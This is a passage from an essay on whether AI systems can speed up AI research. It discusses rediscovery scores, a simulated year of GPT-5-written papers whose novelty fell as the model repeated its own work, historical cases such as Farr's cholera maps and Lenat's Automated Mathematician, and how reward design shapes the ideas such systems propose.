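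A rediscovery score could help estimate the most uncertain number in these calculations, the gain in research productivity from each extra point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on it. The scores would improve the estimate if, among systems of equal general ability, those with higher scores also led to faster projects. A company could test this by randomly assigning its teams ideas from a high-scoring or a low-scoring system and comparing how quickly the teams' models improved. Cunningham and colleagues' own model does not yet include a separate term for research taste, which they list as a subject for future work.

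### Faster but narrower

Even if extrapolation speeds up AI research, a field that relies on it may explore a smaller range of ideas. The synthetic year of AI papers that Ajith and colleagues produced, which was less varied than the real one, shows how this might happen. Starting from the literature at the end of September 2024, their program worked through the year one day at a time:

1. Decide how many papers to produce that day and how many authors each should have, using the pattern of the previous year.
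2. Choose each paper's authors and the earlier papers it will build on.
3. Have GPT-5 write a title and abstract.
4. Add the new papers to the literature, so that later papers can build on them.

For each simulated month, the team scored the novelty of 100 papers by comparing each with its ten closest neighbours, on the same 1-to-10 scale it had used for proposals. Novelty fell over the year when the papers were compared with everything published up to that point, including the simulated papers, but it hardly fell when they were compared only with the real literature from before the simulation. So GPT-5 was increasingly repeating its own recent work rather than drifting back towards old research.

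The calculation about trying 20 ideas at once assumed they would fail independently. If a system's ideas keep resembling one another, a company that tests thousands of them may learn little more than one that tests a few dozen.

Defenders have a good reply: the simulation contains no experiments. GPT-5 wrote the abstracts without doing any of the research, so it had no unexpected results to learn from. In a real laboratory, an idea that should work can fail, and the failure can suggest something nobody had considered. In the invented battery field, researchers who found that additive A stopped working below freezing would look for the reason. The simulation also used one model to write every paper, whereas a real field could combine proposals from several models and from people. Its results are a warning about a system that only writes, but they are much weaker evidence about one that also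 tests what it writes.

One worry, drawn from history, is that prediction can improve without understanding improving. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls the result "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at predicting within their current theories and worse at asking new kinds of question. The essay's best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in mid-nineteenth-century London and found more of them in low-lying areas. He blamed bad air, which he believed collected there, but these areas were in fact closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI system trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak better than he could, but it would have had little basis for identifying water as the cause, because the records concerned air.

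The essay also describes an early case in which a program's rediscoveries led people to expect too much of it. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, which combined simple ideas and kept the interesting results. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But many of the concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program, and its creativity proved limited.

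The Asimov Press essay is less convincing when it applies these lessons to today's systems. It argues that a system trained to predict a dataset is limited to that dataset's concepts. That is true of a program trained only on Farr's tables, but a language model is also trained on text about water, sewers and the arguments of Farr's opponents, so it has concepts that the tables lack. It may still have no reason to use them when bad air already predicts the deaths fairly well. The essay is also about revolutions, and AI could speed up a great deal of research without producing any.

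Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow. They say AI systems may improve rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics, software and making their own algorithms more efficient, and much more slowly at other tasks. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if a system optimizing only for a benchmark score found a way for models to learn from very few examples.

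Companies can also choose what they reward systems for. Wen and colleagues suggest using their trained judge to reward systems for better ideas, and Mule and colleagues suggest the same for theirs. Both judges learned from methods that researchers had already tried, so a system trained on their scores would probably propose more of the kinds of idea that have worked before. Rewarding a system for matching later papers would push it towards whatever the field was about to do anyway. A company could give extra reward for coherent ideas that few researchers are in a position to have, as the crowd-avoiding methods do, but its system would then score lower on rediscovery.
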